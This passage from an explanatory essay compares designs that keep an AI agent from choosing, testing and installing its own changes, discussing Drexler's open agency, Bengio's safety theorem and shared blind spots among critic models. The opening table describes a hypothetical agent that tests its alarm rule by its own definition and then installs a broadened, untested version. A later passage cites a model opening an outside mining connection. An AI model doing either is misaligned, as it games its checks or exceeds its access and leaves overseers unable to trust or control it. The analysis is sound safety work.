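| Writing the change | The agent writes a rule to skip any alarm that clears within five minutes. | The proposer writes the same rule. |
| Testing it | The agent writes its own replay test, using the definition in its notes. The test finds no missed outage. | The evaluator compares the rule with the company's record of failed test bookings. It finds the four-minute outage and rejects the rule. |
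| Installing it | The agent raises the limit to ten minutes, which saves more time, and installs the rule without another test. | The installer has nothing to install. It would also have refused a ten-minute version that the evaluator had not tested. |
| Choosing the next goal | The agent studies only the alarms that its rule let through. | The proposer studies the full record, including the rejected rule. |

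The separated design stops the agent from testing itself by its own definition and from installing something other than what it tested. It also keeps the new rule from filtering the evidence used to choose the next goal, as long as the proposer reads records that the running agent does not control.

Other errors get through both designs. If no short outage had occurred last month, the evaluator would have had no reason to reject the rule. If the engineer had picked the goal "keep recorded incidents low", every component could have done its job and still made the service worse.

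### Execution needs goals too

Any agent with a task has to set some subgoals, so choosing goals can never be entirely separate from carrying them out. An agent that had to ask someone else to choose each step could not work when nobody was available to answer.

The proposals do not require a perfect separation. Drexler allows task agents to plan within limits on time and money, and Fornasiere and colleagues treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. The company could let the running agent set any subgoal that ends with the task and fits its existing permissions, and send all other goals back to whoever selects goals. Zhu and Wang's checker automatically enforces part of this boundary, though the only evidence for it so far comes from their own test cases.

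How much this separation achieves depends on how narrow the tasks are. "Restart the second booking server" leaves the agent little to choose, but an agent told to "make the service reliable" would still choose nearly all its own goals, even if the company's diagram showed the two roles as separate.

### Goals that nobody put there

LawZero's worry about implicit agency is that a component may have learned goals that nobody specified. Drexler's essay starts from the view that large language models do not seek goals, at least before further training. LawZero attributes unspecified goals partly to that further training, so a planner trained this way could bring a goal of its own into every plan it writes.

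Drexler answers that the structure limits the damage even if some components are imperfect. A task agent with an odd goal, a week to work and $200 to spend cannot do much, and the critics can reject a planner's strange proposals. The mining incident at Alibaba partly supports this answer. The company's firewall, which was separate from the model, detected the traffic, but only after the model had opened an outside connection.

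Bengio and colleagues want to prevent hidden goals from forming at all. They accept that training could by accident produce a predictor that steers events, and they try to show that this is very unlikely. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in many related answers, because one wrong answer would rarely be enough to carry out a complicated plan. Their theorem states that, at any point in training,

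probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained, randomly generated predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

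To explain why R should be tiny, Bengio and colleagues describe a mental-health chatbot that can do severe harm only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake among these 10,000, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that made them all would be 10^−20,000. They call the 1% illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. In practice, the mistakes could be closely related. For example, a predictor that had learned to treat all short alarms as harmless would make the same mistake about every short outage, without planning to.

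The theorem follows from simple algebra if we assume that C has a limit, but it is reassuring only if both numbers are small. Nobody can currently calculate either one directly. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. A predictor might also contain knowledge that it cannot express in words, a problem the design only partly solves. LawZero presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

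### Several parts, one model

Drexler notes that large, capable models could fill any or all of the roles in his open agency, so a company could use copies of one model as proposer, critic and task agent. If that model underestimates the importance of short outages, all three copies may do so.

Suppose two critics each miss 10% of harmful proposals. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmful proposals get past both. If they instead share a blind spot that covers 6% of harmful proposals, and their other mistakes are independent, about 6.2% get past both. The second critic then catches fewer than half of the harmful proposals that the first one misses.

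Drexler responds by proposing critics that differ from one another. He also argues that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. Even if he is right about collusion, two copies of a model can make the same mistake without colluding. Scientist AI has a similar weakness, because its guardrail relies on the same predictor whose answers it checks. Bengio and colleagues' safety result excludes harm caused by honest mistakes.

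In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked most of the dangerous commands even though it and the agent were both Claude models, which is evidence that a related model can still be a useful check. But the study doesn't show how many of the missed commands another developer's model would have caught, so the benefit of using varied models is plausible but hasn't been measured.

### The price of separation

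Integrated agents may work better. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes today's agents as models that learned to predict text before engineers connected them to tools and control software. The paper acknowledges that this division makes agents easier to govern, but says it creates a bottleneck between the model and the software. Brains, by contrast, are built for layered feedback control, with prediction as a by-product. If the comparison is sound, a company that combined prediction and control more closely could build a more capable agent than its cautious rivals.

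The slowdown depends on how often the components have to wait for one another. A ten-minute evaluation barely slows an agent that changes its alarm rules once a week. With the same evaluation, a laboratory whose agents complete a change every hour would complete about 21 changes a day instead of 24.

For AI research, Drexler replies that people can guide and monitor the work from outside its central loop without taking part in every step. He also expects competition to give companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. OpenAI's practice is consistent with this so far, since its agents have done very little high-level planning. But overseeing the work from outside the loop gives less protection than taking part in every step, because monitoring alone cannot hold back a harmful change. The company would still need a gate between its research and anything that acts in the world.

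The most relevant measurements come from coding agents. ELITE, which dropped benchmark tests from its loop, nearly matched the Darwin Gödel Machine on the main benchmark in a small fraction of the time, and a company in a race would be tempted to save that time. But ELITE did badly without its quick, fixed checks, so competition may push companies to give up slow, thorough evaluators more than quick ones. A company that gave up the thorough ones would lose its best chance of catching a change like the five-minute rule.
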